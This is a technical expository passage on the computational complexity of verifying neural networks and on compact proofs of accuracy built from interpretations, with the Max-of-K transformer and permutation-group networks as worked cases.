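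It is harder to justify the verdict that a specification holds than the verdict that it fails. One bad input is enough to show failure. Sälzer and Lange instead use a list of which ReLUs are active, since the remaining linear problem can be solved in polynomial time. Proving that a specification holds for all inputs is coNP-complete, so unless NP equals coNP, which most researchers doubt, any given proof system has true specifications with no short proof. An interpretation can help someone find a short proof, but only where one exists.

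Verification can stay hard even when the network is tightly restricted. Sälzer and Lange show that the problem remains NP-hard if every weight and bias must be zero, a single fixed negative value or a single fixed positive value. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, prove that it is NP-complete even if no layer has more than four neurons. They also show that if one such network runs repeatedly on its own output, as a controller does, with no limit on the number of repetitions, no program can decide in general whether the output ever enters a given set. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) likewise concludes that limiting the width alone cannot make verification tractable.

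Approximating the answer is also hard in the worst case. In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) builds a network from a logical formula, using four ReLUs per clause, so that the network's largest output is exactly one third of the number of clauses that can be true together. Håstad had already proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish formulas in which all $m$ clauses can be true together from formulas in which at most $0.9m$ can. The largest output is $m/3$ in the first case and at most $0.3m$ in the second. A fast verifier whose upper bounds were always within 10% of the true maximum could distinguish the two cases, because $1.1 \times 0.3m = 0.33m$ is less than $m/3$. So unless P equals NP, every fast and sound verifier gives upper bounds that are more than 10% too high on some networks.

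### Counting cases and counting sentences

*Reluplex* tested its verifier on 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each. If all 300 could be either active or inactive, there would be $2^{300}$ combinations, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$. A computer checking a billion combinations a second since the Big Bang would have checked roughly $4 \times 10^{26}$. The paper still proved several properties of these networks, because the verifier could ignore many of the ReLUs during its search.

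Those networks have five inputs. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 1,000 positions has

$$50{,}000^{1{,}000} \approx 10^{4699}$$

possible full-length inputs. Most of these are gibberish, but restricting attention to sensible text wouldn't bring the number anywhere near what a computer can enumerate, and someone would have to define "sensible text" first.

Verification is usually no easier when the possible inputs form a finite list instead of a continuum. Linear constraints can be solved in polynomial time over the real numbers, but solving them over whole numbers is NP-complete. In the 3-SAT construction, the ReLUs that compute $|x_i - \tfrac12|$ serve only to rule out inputs between 0 and 1, so discrete inputs would make them unnecessary. In *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) show that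 verification remains NP-complete for networks that compute with numbers of fixed precision, as every real computer does. An earlier result seemed to show higher complexity, but they attribute this to its richer specifications, which could refer to individual bits, rather than to the rounding.

Verifiers therefore often replace the list of sentences with a continuous region that contains all of their vectors. Suppose one position may hold either of two synonyms, with vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. The smallest box around them also contains $(1, 1)$, which belongs to neither word. If the next neuron adds the two coordinates, its value is 1 for both words but ranges from 0 to 2 over the box. The box introduces this imprecision before the verifier approximates any part of the network.

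A ReLU layer can fold a simple region into as many as $2^n$ flat-sided pieces, where $n$ is the number of neurons that can switch. Tracking the exact set of activations is therefore impractical, so verifiers approximate it by enclosing it in a simpler shape. Many networks use smooth functions such as GELU instead of ReLU. For these, Bournez and colleagues note that it is uncertain whether a program could decide every specification exactly, because the answer depends on contested mathematical hypotheses. If the specification allows a small tolerance, the problem is again NP-complete, even with only six neurons per layer.

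The general results for transformers are worse. According to *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024), no program can decide for every transformer encoder whether it accepts at least one text. The problem becomes decidable if text length is bounded or the arithmetic has fixed precision, and deployed models satisfy both conditions. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) considers simplified transformers in which each attention head attends to exactly one position. Deciding whether two of them accept the same texts is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory needed can grow exponentially with the size of the transformers. These results make it hard, in the worst case, to prove that a replacement model is equivalent to the original on texts of every length. They matter less for bounding the error of one layer over a limited region.

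### Finding a circuit

All of these theorems start from a given specification, but a researcher studying a circuit also has to find the circuit. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, analyse this search in multilayer perceptrons and classify many questions about circuits as tractable or intractable.

Finding a sufficient circuit below a given size is intractable, even if the circuit only has to reproduce the network's output on a single input. Anyone can check a proposed circuit by running it on that input, but a network with $n$ neurons has $2^n$ subsets to choose from. It is also intractable to find a small set of neurons whose deletion changes the output, or a small set to clamp at a chosen value or patch with activations from another run. Many of these problems stay hard even when features of the network or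 the circuit are bounded, or when an approximate solution is enough.

Less demanding questions can be answered quickly. Finding the neurons that respond above a threshold to every input in one list and to none in another takes one run per input. A quick search can also find what Adolfi and colleagues call a quasi-minimal circuit, which reproduces the output and contains at least one neuron whose removal would break it, though many of its other neurons may be unnecessary. For a single input, the search puts the neurons in any order and considers deleting them one at a time. The full network reproduces the output and the empty one is assumed not to, so at some point a deletion must break a working circuit. Binary search finds such a point in about $\log_2 n$ runs, or 12 runs for 3,000 neurons. The result depends on the order of the neurons, and the circuit may be nearly as large as the whole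 network.

Finding a circuit that works on all inputs is harder in a different way, because checking even one candidate is a verification problem. The question is whether there is a circuit whose outputs match the network's for every input. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) deals with a question of the same form, whether there is a single trigger pattern that fools a network across its inputs. A bounded number of calls to a verifier cannot replace the search over triggers. Automated searches for globally faithful circuits probably face a similar obstacle, and in practice they use heuristics.

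### Several explanations for one behaviour

Even a successful search may not determine which explanation is right. Interpreting a network means identifying which part of it matters and which algorithm that part runs, and both can be ambiguous. The two circuits in the toy network from Hadad and colleagues differ in both respects. One copies the second input, while the other compares the two inputs and then undoes the comparison.

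One circuit can also have more than one reading. A small network for exclusive or, with inputs 0 or 1, is

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1), \quad y = h_1 - 2h_2,$$

where the answer is True if $y > \tfrac12$. On one reading the network does logic: $h_1$ stands for "at least one input is 1", $h_2$ stands for "both are 1", and the answer is True if the first holds and the second doesn't. On another it does arithmetic: $h_1$ counts the ones, $h_2$ is the carry digit, and the network subtracts twice the carry from the count. Patching can combine any of the three values of $h_1$ with either value of $h_2$, and on all six combinations both readings predict the network's answer. Patching does rule out some readings. If $h_1$ held the count and the answer depended only on whether the count is odd, copying $h_1 = 1$ into a run on $(1, 1)$ should give True,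 but the network computes $1 - 2 = -1$ and answers False.

In larger models, the circuit found also depends on the choice of examples. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that swapping the examples that define a concept for equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit, and cites work in which paraphrasing the prompts had a similar effect. Some of this variation probably comes from noise in the search methods, and some may come from redundancy in the networks.

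More than one interpretation may work for the same network, and how much this matters depends on what the proof is for. If the aim is to bound the network's error rate, any interpretation that yields a good bound will do. A researcher who wants to remove a behaviour by deleting its circuit needs a separate theorem about the network without that circuit, because a second circuit may then produce the same behaviour. An auditor who proves that one harmless algorithm accounts for the outputs on some set of inputs has not proved that the network computes nothing else.

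### From the worst case to trained networks

NP-completeness means that some networks are hard to verify, assuming P and NP differ. The networks in these proofs are built to encode logical formulas, and trained networks may well be easier to verify. Verifiers regularly handle networks with far more neurons than exhaustive search could, including the aircraft controllers and much larger image classifiers.

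Verification succeeds in practice partly because the problem takes polynomial time when the number of ReLUs is bounded, as Sälzer and Lange point out. ReLUs that cannot switch on or off within the input region don't count towards that number. If 20 can switch, the verifier has about a million linear problems to solve, which is manageable. Most neurons may be fixed around a single photograph, but nearly all of them can probably switch over the whole input distribution, since a ReLU that never switches does nothing that a linear layer couldn't. The practical successes are therefore weaker evidence about global properties than about local ones.

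Soltanalian's main theorem shows that hard networks can remain hard to verify after random noise is added to their weights. This rules out the strongest version of the idea that hardness depends on weights lining up exactly, which the noise of training would destroy. Soltanalian builds networks from formulas, with weights between −1 and 1, and adds independent random noise with a standard deviation of $2^{-11}$, about 0.0005, to every weight and bias. The gap between the largest outputs of safe and unsafe networks extends $m/60 \approx 0.017m$ on either side of the threshold, where $m$ is the number of clauses in the formula. The expected effect of the noise also grows with $m$, but stays below about $0.009m$. The right answer therefore survives with probability at least $1 - e^{-m/8}$, and the noisy networks are as hard as the originals. Unless randomised algorithms can solve NP problems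 efficiently, no exact verifier is fast on average over the noise for every starting network. Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard, and this noise is very different from the randomness of gradient descent.

A trained network would be easy to verify if it had structure that a proof could use. Consider a network that adds up the absolute values of 150 inputs between −1 and 1, using two ReLUs for each. It has 300 ReLUs, like the aircraft controllers, and we want to prove that its output never exceeds 150. A branch-and-bound verifier that relies on plain intervals has to split on the sign of every input, because a single unsplit input contributes 2 to the bound instead of 1. This produces $2^{150}$, or about $10^{45}$, cases. Someone who knows that the network is a sum of separate absolute values can bound each one with two cases and add the results, for a total of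 300 cases. The 3-SAT network contains almost the same absolute-value units, but it is hard to verify because its clauses link the inputs, and nobody knows a general way to separate them.

*Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) shows the same contrast for a question close to circuit discovery, whether an input can be removed without changing a system's decisions. Checking this for one input is coNP-complete when the system is described by a compact circuit. But Simas also audits a digit classifier that reads 16 image blocks, each with four possible values. The classifier is a decision tree whose leaves divide the inputs into boxes with one prediction each, so the audit can compare boxes instead of checking all $4^{16}$ (about 4.3 billion) combinations. On 510 held-out inputs, 11 blocks are enough to recover every decision, but over all combinations, 15 are necessary. For each of the four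 extra blocks, there is a pair of inputs that match on the 11 blocks but get different predictions.

The tree's structure was explicit, but in a trained neural network someone has to find the structure, and no general theorem guarantees that any exists. Proving that none exists is also difficult. A partial decomposition leaves some structureless error, and a sound proof has to assume that this error combines in the worst possible way.

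## A proof built from an interpretation: the Max-of-K transformer

Gross and colleagues tested whether an interpretation can supply the structure that a short proof needs. They used a transformer small enough to interpret almost completely. It reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest, a task they call Max-of-K, here with K = 4. They could find the network's exact accuracy by running it on all $64^4$ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, then compare every bound with that figure.

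They trained 151 models from different random seeds, each on 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5% of all possible sequences. On average, the models get 99.92% of all sequences right. They aimed to certify as much of that accuracy as possible with far less computation than running the model on every input requires.

### What the network does

Each model has one layer with a single attention head and no MLP. Every token is a vector of 32 numbers, and the whole model has about 8,300 weights. The only nonlinear step is the one that computes the attention weights, so we can multiply the weight matrices together and describe the model with a few tables. For a sequence $t_1, t_2, t_3, t_4$, and leaving out two small tables for the effect of position, the output is

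$$\sum_{i=1}^{4} w_i\,V_{t_i} + D_{t_4}, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{A_{t_4,t_i}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{4} e^{A_{t_4,t_j}}}.$$

This is a list of 64 scores, called logits, one for each possible answer. The model's answer is the number with the highest logit. $A$ is a 64-by-64 table of attention scores, which the formula on the right (softmax) turns into weights $w_i$ that add up to 1. Row $V_t$ lists what attending to token $t$ adds to each logit, and row $D_{t_4}$ lists what the last token adds directly.

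The interpretation is that the model attends most to the largest number and copies whatever it attends to. In $A$, the attention score rises by about 1.24 for each increase of one in the token, and it hardly depends on the last token. Softmax exponentiates the scores, so each number gets about 3.4 times the weight of a number one smaller. In the sequence 12, 50, 47, 30, the 50 gets about 98% of the attention. In the harder sequence 49, 50, 49, 49, it still gets 53%.

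A singular value decomposition supports this reading. It writes a table as a sum of simpler tables, each a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers and scaled by its singular value. For the attention table, the largest singular value is about 7,800 and the next is about 13, so a single column and row reproduce nearly the whole table. The column has an entry for each possible last token and is almost constant, while the row has an entry for each token that could receive attention and increases with the size of the number.

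The copying table $V$ is less regular. For tokens above about 7, the largest entry in row $t$ is for answer $t$, so attending to a token favours that token as the answer. This can fail for smaller tokens, but the failure matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in roughly 0.01% of sequences. Position seems to play no useful part. When Gross and colleagues removed its effect on attention, average accuracy went from 0.9992 to 0.9993.

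An ordinary interpretability paper could stop here, but no bound on the accuracy follows from this evidence yet.

### A program and an argument

The theorem to prove is that a particular trained model has accuracy of at least $b$. Gross and colleagues split the proof into two parts. $C$ is a program that takes a model's weights and returns a number. $Q$ is a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are:

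$$\forall \mathcal{M}': \quad C(\mathcal{M}') \le \mathbb{E}_{(l,t)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,[f(l, \mathcal{M}'(t))].$$

Here $f$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\mathcal{D}$ makes all sequences equally likely. Running $C$ on the trained weights gives $b$, and the record of that run together with $Q$ is the proof. $Q$ is short even compared with the list of weights, so they measure proof length by the number of arithmetic operations in the run. Jason Gross, who led the work, told Filan, in *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, a podcast interview from March 2025, that $C$ is a PyTorch program and $Q$ a pen-and-paper argument, though one could write both in a proof assistant. (The proofs treat the arithmetic as exact, which leaves rounding error to be dealt with separately.)

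The interpretation affects only the design of $C$, so a mistaken one would weaken the bound without making the theorem false.

One can also prove a lower bound on accuracy without any interpretation, by running the model on some of the inputs, counting the right answers, and treating all other inputs as wrong. For a nearly perfect model, running half the inputs certifies an accuracy of about one half, and running a tenth certifies about a tenth. Gross uses this linear relationship as the baseline. An interpretation helps to the extent that a proof based on it gets a higher bound for the same number of operations.

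### From 16.8 million sequences to 180,000 cases

The brute-force proof, in which $C$ runs the model on every sequence, takes the most computation, about $2^{47}$ operations. Its bound equals the true accuracy. For sequences of four numbers this takes only a minute or so, but each additional number multiplies the count of sequences by 64.

Much of this work is repetitive. Gross and colleagues prove that if a model answers 50 for the sequences (20, 50, 20, 30) and (10, 50, 10, 30), it also answers 50 for (20, 50, 10, 30). They call a sequence pure if it contains at most three different tokens: the largest, the last and one other. The first two sequences are pure, and the third is a mixture of them.

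To see why the mixture is safe, take any wrong answer $r$ and let $v_t = V_{t,r} - V_{t,50}$, the lead over the right answer that $r$ gains when the model attends to token $t$. The total lead that $r$ gets through attention is

$$\frac{N}{D} = \frac{\sum_i e^{A_{30,t_i}}\, v_{t_i}}{\sum_i e^{A_{30,t_i}}}.$$

The mixture has one 20 and one 10, while one pure sequence has two 20s and the other has two 10s. Its numerator and denominator are therefore the averages of the pure sequences' numerators and denominators, so its fraction lies between theirs. For example, if the pure sequences give $-1900/120 \approx -15.8$ and $-1880/104 \approx -18.1$, the mixture gives $-1890/112 \approx -16.9$. The direct contribution of the last token is the same in all three sequences, so if $r$ has a lower logit than 50 in both pure sequences, it does in the mixture too.

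The proof has to track how much attention each token receives. A cruder proof would use only the fact that attention takes a weighted average, and assume that all the weight goes to whichever token does the most harm. A model that puts no attention on the largest number cannot find it, so the cruder proof gives an accuracy bound of 0%.

$C$ can treat position crudely because the tables for position have small entries. It assumes the least favourable order of the tokens, which Gross and colleagues call a pessimal ablation. This works like patching, but the result is a proof because the substituted values are those that would hurt performance most, rather than zeros or averages.

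One case remains for each combination of largest token, last token, other token and number of copies of the other token. That makes about 180,000 cases instead of 16.8 million sequences. The number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, hence the name "cubic proof".

$C$ then counts the sequences that these cases cover. Suppose the last number is 30, one of the other three is 50, and the remaining two are smaller than 50. There are $3 \times 50^2 = 7{,}500$ such sequences. If the pure sequences come out right when the other token is from 0 to 47, but not when it is 48 or 49, the proof certifies $3 \times 48^2 = 6{,}912$ of them. It counts the other 588 as wrong, even though the model may well answer most of them correctly.

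Losses of this kind bring the bound down to 0.953 on average, for a model whose true accuracy is 0.9992. The proof takes about $2^{25}$ operations, 4 million times fewer than brute force. Running the model directly with that many operations would cover about 4 of the 16.8 million sequences, and so certify an accuracy of about 0.0000002. The paper's estimate of the operations needed for brute force looks high for such a small model. At two operations per weight per token, the same number of operations would cover about 500 sequences, still only 0.003% of them.

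Gross told Filan that this step needs very little understanding beyond knowing that the model gets its answer by attending to a single token and that everything else can go into the error. Yet this step removes the exponential growth. Gross and colleagues trained another 604 models on longer sequences or a larger vocabulary, and the cubic proof certified average accuracies of 94.1% for five numbers, 91.4% for ten and 88.4% for twenty, all in under two minutes. Brute force for twenty numbers would take about $2^{148}$ operations, or about $2^{70}$ times the computation used to train GPT-3.

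### Two tokens at a time

To shorten the proof further, $C$ has to avoid checking three tokens together. We need the rest of the interpretation to determine which combinations it can safely skip.

The proof needs less computation partly because the model gives little attention to tokens well below the largest. A smaller token can favour a wrong answer by about 43 logits if it gets all the attention. But its weight relative to the largest token shrinks by a factor of 3.4 for each step between them, so the harm falls to about 13 logits for a token one below the largest, 1.1 for three below, and 0.3 for four below. The largest token itself usually puts the right answer at least 7 logits ahead, so once the gap between the tokens is big enough, it hardly matters which smaller token is present.

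$C$ uses a table that lists a gap for each combination of largest token, last token and number of smaller tokens. If the gap is 3, for example, $C$ considers all tokens at least 3 below the largest and builds a worst case by combining the strongest attention that any of them attracts with the most harmful content that any of them has, even if these belong to different tokens. If the model would still give the right answer in this worst case, $C$ counts every sequence with that gap as right. It counts any sequence with a smaller token closer than that to the largest as wrong. In the model that Gross and colleagues studied most closely, the gaps are mostly between 1 and 5, and this last rule alone counts about 6.9% of sequences as wrong.

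A straightforward search for the best gaps takes longer than the brute-force proof. The search doesn't count toward proof length, because the finished proof only has to list the gaps and check them. The weeks a researcher spent interpreting the network don't count either. Proof length measures only how much work it takes to be convinced that the result holds, so a short proof may have taken a lot of work to find.

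The other saving comes from handling sums in pieces, and here a careless proof loses a great deal. Suppose we need the minimum of $f(x,y) + g(y,z)$ but can only afford to look at two variables at once. Let

$$f(x,y) = k(y) + x, \qquad g(y,z) = -k(y) + z,$$

where $k(y)$ is either 0 or 10, and $x$ and $z$ are each $-1$ or $1$. The $k$ terms cancel, so the true minimum is $-2$. If we minimise the two functions separately, $f$ reaches $-1$ when $k = 0$ and $g$ reaches $-11$ when $k = 10$. The resulting bound of $-12$ is far too low, because it needs $k$ to be 0 and 10 at the same time.

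The "mean+diff" trick fixes this. We take the average of $f$ over $x$, written $\bar f(y)$, and move it across to $g$:

$$\min_{x,y,z}\,[f + g] \;\ge\; \min_{y,z}\,[\bar f(y) + g(y,z)] + \min_{x,y}\,[f(x,y) - \bar f(y)].$$

In the example $\bar f(y) = k(y)$, so both terms on the right are $-1$ and the bound is exactly $-2$. The inequality always holds, but it helps only if $f$ depends mainly on $y$. The interpretation shows where this is true. For instance, the last token has little influence on the attention scores. The trick raises the accuracy that the sub-cubic proof certifies from 0.349 to 0.702, for about the same $2^{21}$ operations.

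### Replacing the attention table

So far $C$ has used the exact attention table $A$, computed by multiplying four weight matrices. For a large vocabulary, this multiplication is itself one of the slow steps. Since a single column and row reproduce nearly all of $A$, $C$ can use those instead and bound the rest. Gross and colleagues call this a low-rank approximation, because a table built from one column and one row has rank one.

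Softmax depends only on differences between scores, so what matters is how far apart the leftover errors in one row can be. For a product of two matrices $A'B$, a quick bound on this is

$$\max_{i,j}\,\big[(A'B)_{r,i} - (A'B)_{r,j}\big] \;\le\; \sum_k |A'_{r,k}|\, \max_{i,j}\,(B_{k,i} - B_{k,j}).$$

The bound can be computed without multiplying the matrices, but it does not account for cancellation. If row $r$ of $A'$ is $(1, -1)$ and both rows of $B$ are $(3, 0)$, row $r$ of the product is $(0, 0)$, so the true difference is 0, but the bound is $3 + 3 = 6$.

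Applying the approximation once, to part of the product, lowers the accuracy bound only slightly, from 0.702 to 0.675. If $C$ instead bounds the leftover through its largest singular value, the accuracy bound is 0.284. The choice of method matters even more for the table $D$, the direct contribution of the last token, where the row-difference bound gives 0.633 and the singular value gives 0.0000034. The second figure corresponds to 57 of 16.8 million sequences, probably those that repeat one number four times, on which the model can hardly make a mistake.

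At this model size, these low-rank proofs take between $2^{21}$ and $2^{22}$ operations, about the same as the sub-cubic proof they start from. They would be shorter only with a larger vocabulary or a wider model. Gross and colleagues also found no comparable shortcut for the copying table $V$. This may be partly because the model passes 64 tokens through vectors of 32 numbers, so it cannot copy them all independently, and nobody has found a compact description of how it copies them as well as it does.

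### Length, tightness and understanding

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 versions of $C$ in all: brute force, the cubic proof and 100 sub-cubic variants. They ran them on each of the 151 models. These are the averages for some of them:

| Proof | Operations | Certified accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | $2^{47}$ | 0.9992 | $2^{30}$ |
| Cubic | $2^{25}$ | 0.953 | $2^{14}$ |
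| Sub-cubic | $2^{21}$ | 0.702 | $2^{13}$ |
| Sub-cubic without mean+diff | $2^{21}$ | 0.349 | $2^{13}$ |
| Low-rank attention | $2^{22}$ | 0.675 | $2^{12}$ |
| Low-rank attention, each matrix bounded separately | $2^{21}$ | 0.316 | $2^{12}$ |

The last column is the paper's measure of how much a proof leaves unexplained. It counts the numbers one would still have to look up in the model after accepting everything the proof assumes about the model's structure. Brute force assumes nothing, so it treats the model as a lookup table with 64 logits for each of 16.8 million sequences, or $2^{30}$ numbers. The cubic proof needs only the three tables described above and the two small ones for position. These five tables have 12,800 entries in total, or about $2^{14}$.

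The shorter proofs leave fewer dimensions unexplained, which Gross and colleagues take as evidence that a short proof requires understanding. The correlation is partly built in, since one way to shorten a proof is to stop looking up numbers that the interpretation predicts. Still, the interpretation could have been useless, with every short proof giving a bound of zero, but some short proofs gave nonzero bounds.

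They also tested whether a more accurate interpretation gives a tighter bound. The ratio of the first two singular values of the attention table measures how close the table is to rank one, and so how accurate the rank-one description is. This ratio averages 620 but varies between models. Among sub-cubic proofs that use the rank-one approximation, models with a higher ratio get higher bounds. In the group with the clearest trend, an increase of 100 in the ratio goes with a bound that recovers about 2 percentage points more of the true accuracy. The ratio accounts for 41% of the variation between models in that group, and for between 22% and 42% with longer sequences. All the models in a group use the same proof method, so differences in proof length can't explain the trend. This is decent evidence that more accurate interpretations give tighter bounds, though it comes from one kind of model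 and one part of the interpretation.

Among proofs of similar length, better understanding tightens the bound. When all the proofs are pooled, the relationship seems to reverse, because the researchers used their understanding to shorten proofs, and shorter proofs discard more detail.

The proofs confirmed some details about the model. For example, replacing every row of $D$ with the average row barely changes the bound, so the direct contribution hardly depends on what the last token is. But Gross and colleagues acknowledge that they learned nothing qualitatively new from the proofs.

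### Structureless error

The bound of 0.316 in the table shows a weakness of the method. In that proof, $C$ does not multiply out any part of the attention table. It separates the largest components from the rest of each of the four weight matrices, tracks them exactly, and bounds the product of the four remainders. These remainders look like noise, with entries that roughly follow a normal distribution.

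The true effect of this noise is tiny. In the model that Gross and colleagues examined most closely, it changes the difference between two attention scores by at most 1.85, in units in which one step in the size of a number is worth about 7. Proving that it is tiny without doing the multiplication is much harder:

| How $C$ bounds the leftover error | Bound | In steps of token size |
|---|---|---|
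| Multiply everything and look | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply part of the product, then use row differences | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Multiply everything, use the largest singular value | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| Use the largest singular value of each matrix | 43 | 6 |
| Use row differences for each matrix | 97 | 14 |
| Use the overall size (Frobenius norm) of each matrix | 2,732 | 390 |

An error of 0.3 steps could never make the model prefer 49 to 50. With an error of 14 steps, the proof cannot rule out that the model prefers 37 to 50, so $C$ can certify the model's answer only when every other number is either equal to the largest or at least 14 below it. About 40% of sequences meet that condition, which is reasonably close to the certified accuracy of 0.316. An error of 390 steps exceeds the whole range from 0 to 63, so nothing can be certified. Gross and colleagues describe the accuracy bound from separate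 approximations as trivial, which is accurate for the cruder methods but slightly understates the best one.

The same thing happens in a simple sum. When 1,000 terms of size 0.01 have random signs, most of them cancel, and the total is typically about 0.3 ($0.01 \times \sqrt{1000}$). If all the signs agreed, the total would be 10. A proof that uses only the size of the terms can't establish a bound below 10, which is about 30 times the typical value. If the result feeds into a second sum of the same kind, the bound becomes about 1,000 times the typical value. This is structureless error, in which no single term matters and no pattern explains why the terms cancel. A proof that doesn't examine the terms one by one must therefore allow for the case in which they don't cancel.

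Gross and colleagues suspect that this is common, and that many networks have no short, human-readable reason why small errors don't build up across layers. In the interview, Gross compared the problem to explaining how a person grows. A proof would have to describe the growth processes and also show that no molecule anywhere in the body acts like a poison, even one that kills in minute doses. Interpretability researchers mostly study the mechanisms that are present and spend little time showing that harmful ones are absent.

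Filan objected that multiplying a few matrices takes little compute compared with running a model on every input. Gross agreed, and said it would be feasible even for the attention tables of large models. The problem is harder when there are nonlinear functions between the matrices, because there is no single product to compute and one has to consider all the ways the nonlinearities might behave.

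### How far the method might go

The models in this experiment avoid that problem because they have no MLP. They also have no layer normalization, a rescaling step found in almost all language models, and their task can be defined exactly in one sentence. Gross and colleagues list MLPs, layer normalization and tasks without such a definition as future work, and some of them have since written compact proofs for small networks with MLPs. In a conference presentation of the results, Gross and colleagues added another open problem, that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of layers.

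An average accuracy is also a weak guarantee if the concern is rare but serious failures. However, the model provably gets every sequence that $C$ counts as right, so the proof certifies particular kinds of input as well as an overall rate. The argument also works if some kinds have more weight than others. But as Gross pointed out, the bound may be much worse if the weight falls on inputs that the proof handles badly.

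For language models, Gross described a plan based on crosscoders, the replacement networks that take several layers as input at once. The proof would first compute how well the model would perform if the crosscoder were exact, then bound the difference from its actual performance. Instead of checking every text separately, it would check pairs of features for interactions, which would take roughly the compute of one model run multiplied by the square of the number of features. Gross expected that the final bounds would almost certainly be vacuous. A more realistic use would be to find the features whose interactions contribute most to the error, which would show where the interpretation is missing something.

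Gross nonetheless told Filan that so far nothing had looked like a fundamental obstacle to scaling proofs up, and proposed two remedies for the noise. Some of the noise serves no purpose anywhere in the network, and further training (fine-tuning) could suppress it until a worst-case bound becomes practical. The rest comes from circuits that do useful work elsewhere, so it can't simply be removed. For this, Gross suggests derandomization, which means replacing an arrangement that works by chance with one that works by design. For instance, random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly perpendicular, but confirming this for 10,000 of them means checking about 50 million pairs. If the directions were chosen by a systematic rule, a short argument about the rule could cover every pair. Researchers have also tried estimating the typical effect of the noise in the Max-of-K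 model instead of bounding the worst case.

Both of Gross's remedies change the network. Gross did not expect useful proofs about unmodified deployed models, beyond running them on every input and merging a few nearly identical cases. Gross saw more hope in high-stakes uses, where a developer might accept a modified model and much extra cost in return for a guarantee. This is an informed judgement, but in 2025 it rested on work with very small networks, and nobody had yet shown that fine-tuning or derandomization could remove enough noise from a large one.

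## Proofs for networks that learned group operations and modular addition

Gross and colleagues had one interpretation of the Max-of-K transformer and used proofs to assess how good it was. For networks trained to multiply permutations, two research teams had studied the same architecture on the same task and published different accounts of the algorithm it learned, so researchers could test whether a proof can help choose between interpretations. Jason Gross told Filan that the compact-proofs project began as a search for proofs and became a way to measure explanations.

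### Multiplying permutations

A permutation of five objects is a way of rearranging them, and there are $5 \times 4 \times 3 \times 2 \times 1 = 120$ permutations. Performing one permutation after another gives a permutation, so we can multiply them, writing $xy$ for "apply $y$, then $x$". The order matters. If $x$ swaps 1 and 2, and $y$ swaps 2 and 3, then $xy$ sends 3 to 1 but $yx$ sends 3 to 2. The identity $e$ moves nothing, and every permutation $x$ has an inverse $x^{-1}$ that undoes it. Mathematicians call a set with this kind of multiplication a group, and they call the group of these 120 permutations $S_5$.

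The network receives two permutations, $x$ and $y$, and has to pick their product from the 120 possible answers. It treats each permutation as an arbitrary symbol, so training has to produce any group structure it uses. It has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, and its logit for the answer $z$ is

$$f(z \mid x, y) = \beta(z) + \sum_i u_i(z)\,\mathrm{ReLU}[\,l_i(x) + r_i(y)\,].$$

Each neuron $i$ therefore has three tables of 120 numbers, $l_i$, $r_i$ and $u_i$, and the biases $\beta$ form one more table. An interpretation has to describe what the tables contain and explain why the sum is largest at $z = xy$.

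### Matrices or cosets

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed an algorithm based on matrices. "Representation" has a narrower meaning in group theory than elsewhere in this subject. A group representation assigns a matrix $\rho(x)$ to each group element $x$ so that $\rho(x)\rho(y) = \rho(xy)$. For example, the 5-by-5 matrices that rearrange the coordinates of a vector form a representation of $S_5$. They all leave the vector $(1,1,1,1,1)$ unchanged, and removing that direction leaves the four-dimensional standard representation, which is irreducible, meaning that it doesn't split into smaller representations.

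On this account, the network looks up $\rho(x)$ and $\rho(y)$, uses its ReLUs to multiply them, and scores each answer $z$ by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $\rho(xy)\rho(z^{-1})$. In the standard representation, this trace is one less than the number of objects that $xy$ and $z$ send to the same place. The right answer scores 4, and a wrong answer scores at most 2 because two different permutations agree on at most three of the five objects.

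The logits of the network that Chughtai and colleagues examined most closely fit this account well. The traces of the standard representation and the sign representation together explained 84.8% of the logits' variance. The sign representation is 1 for permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 for the rest. Using only these two patterns as the logits lowered the test loss by 70%. But the account does not explain how a layer of ReLUs multiplies two matrices.

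Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the setup and reached a different conclusion. They found that nearly every neuron's tables were almost constant on the cosets of some subgroup, a smaller group inside $S_5$. For example, the permutations that leave object 1 in place form a subgroup. Sorting all 120 permutations by which object they send to place 1 gives five classes of 24, which are cosets of that subgroup.

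In one of their examples, $l(x)$ depends only on the object $k$ that $x$ sends to place 1, and $r(y)$ depends only on the place $j$ to which $y$ sends object 5:

$$l(x) = 6 - 2k, \qquad r(y) = 2j - 6, \qquad l(x) + r(y) = 2(j - k).$$

The sum is zero exactly when $j = k$, which is when $xy$ sends 5 to 1. Because of the ReLU, the neuron fires only if $j > k$, but a second neuron with the signs reversed can fire when $j < k$. If either fires, the network can rule out every answer that sends 5 to 1. Other neurons do the same for the remaining combinations of object and place, leaving only one answer.

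Stander and colleagues tested the coset account by changing parts of the network and measuring the effect on its performance. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, repeated the tests on networks trained to add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, the group's only subgroups are the identity and the whole group, so these networks can't be using the coset algorithm, yet they passed the same tests. Reversing the sign of one input table cut accuracy to 0%, reversing both left it above 99%, and replacing ReLU with the absolute value lowered the loss. Passing these tests is therefore only weak evidence for the coset account, although failing them could have refuted it.

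### Vectors that the group permutes

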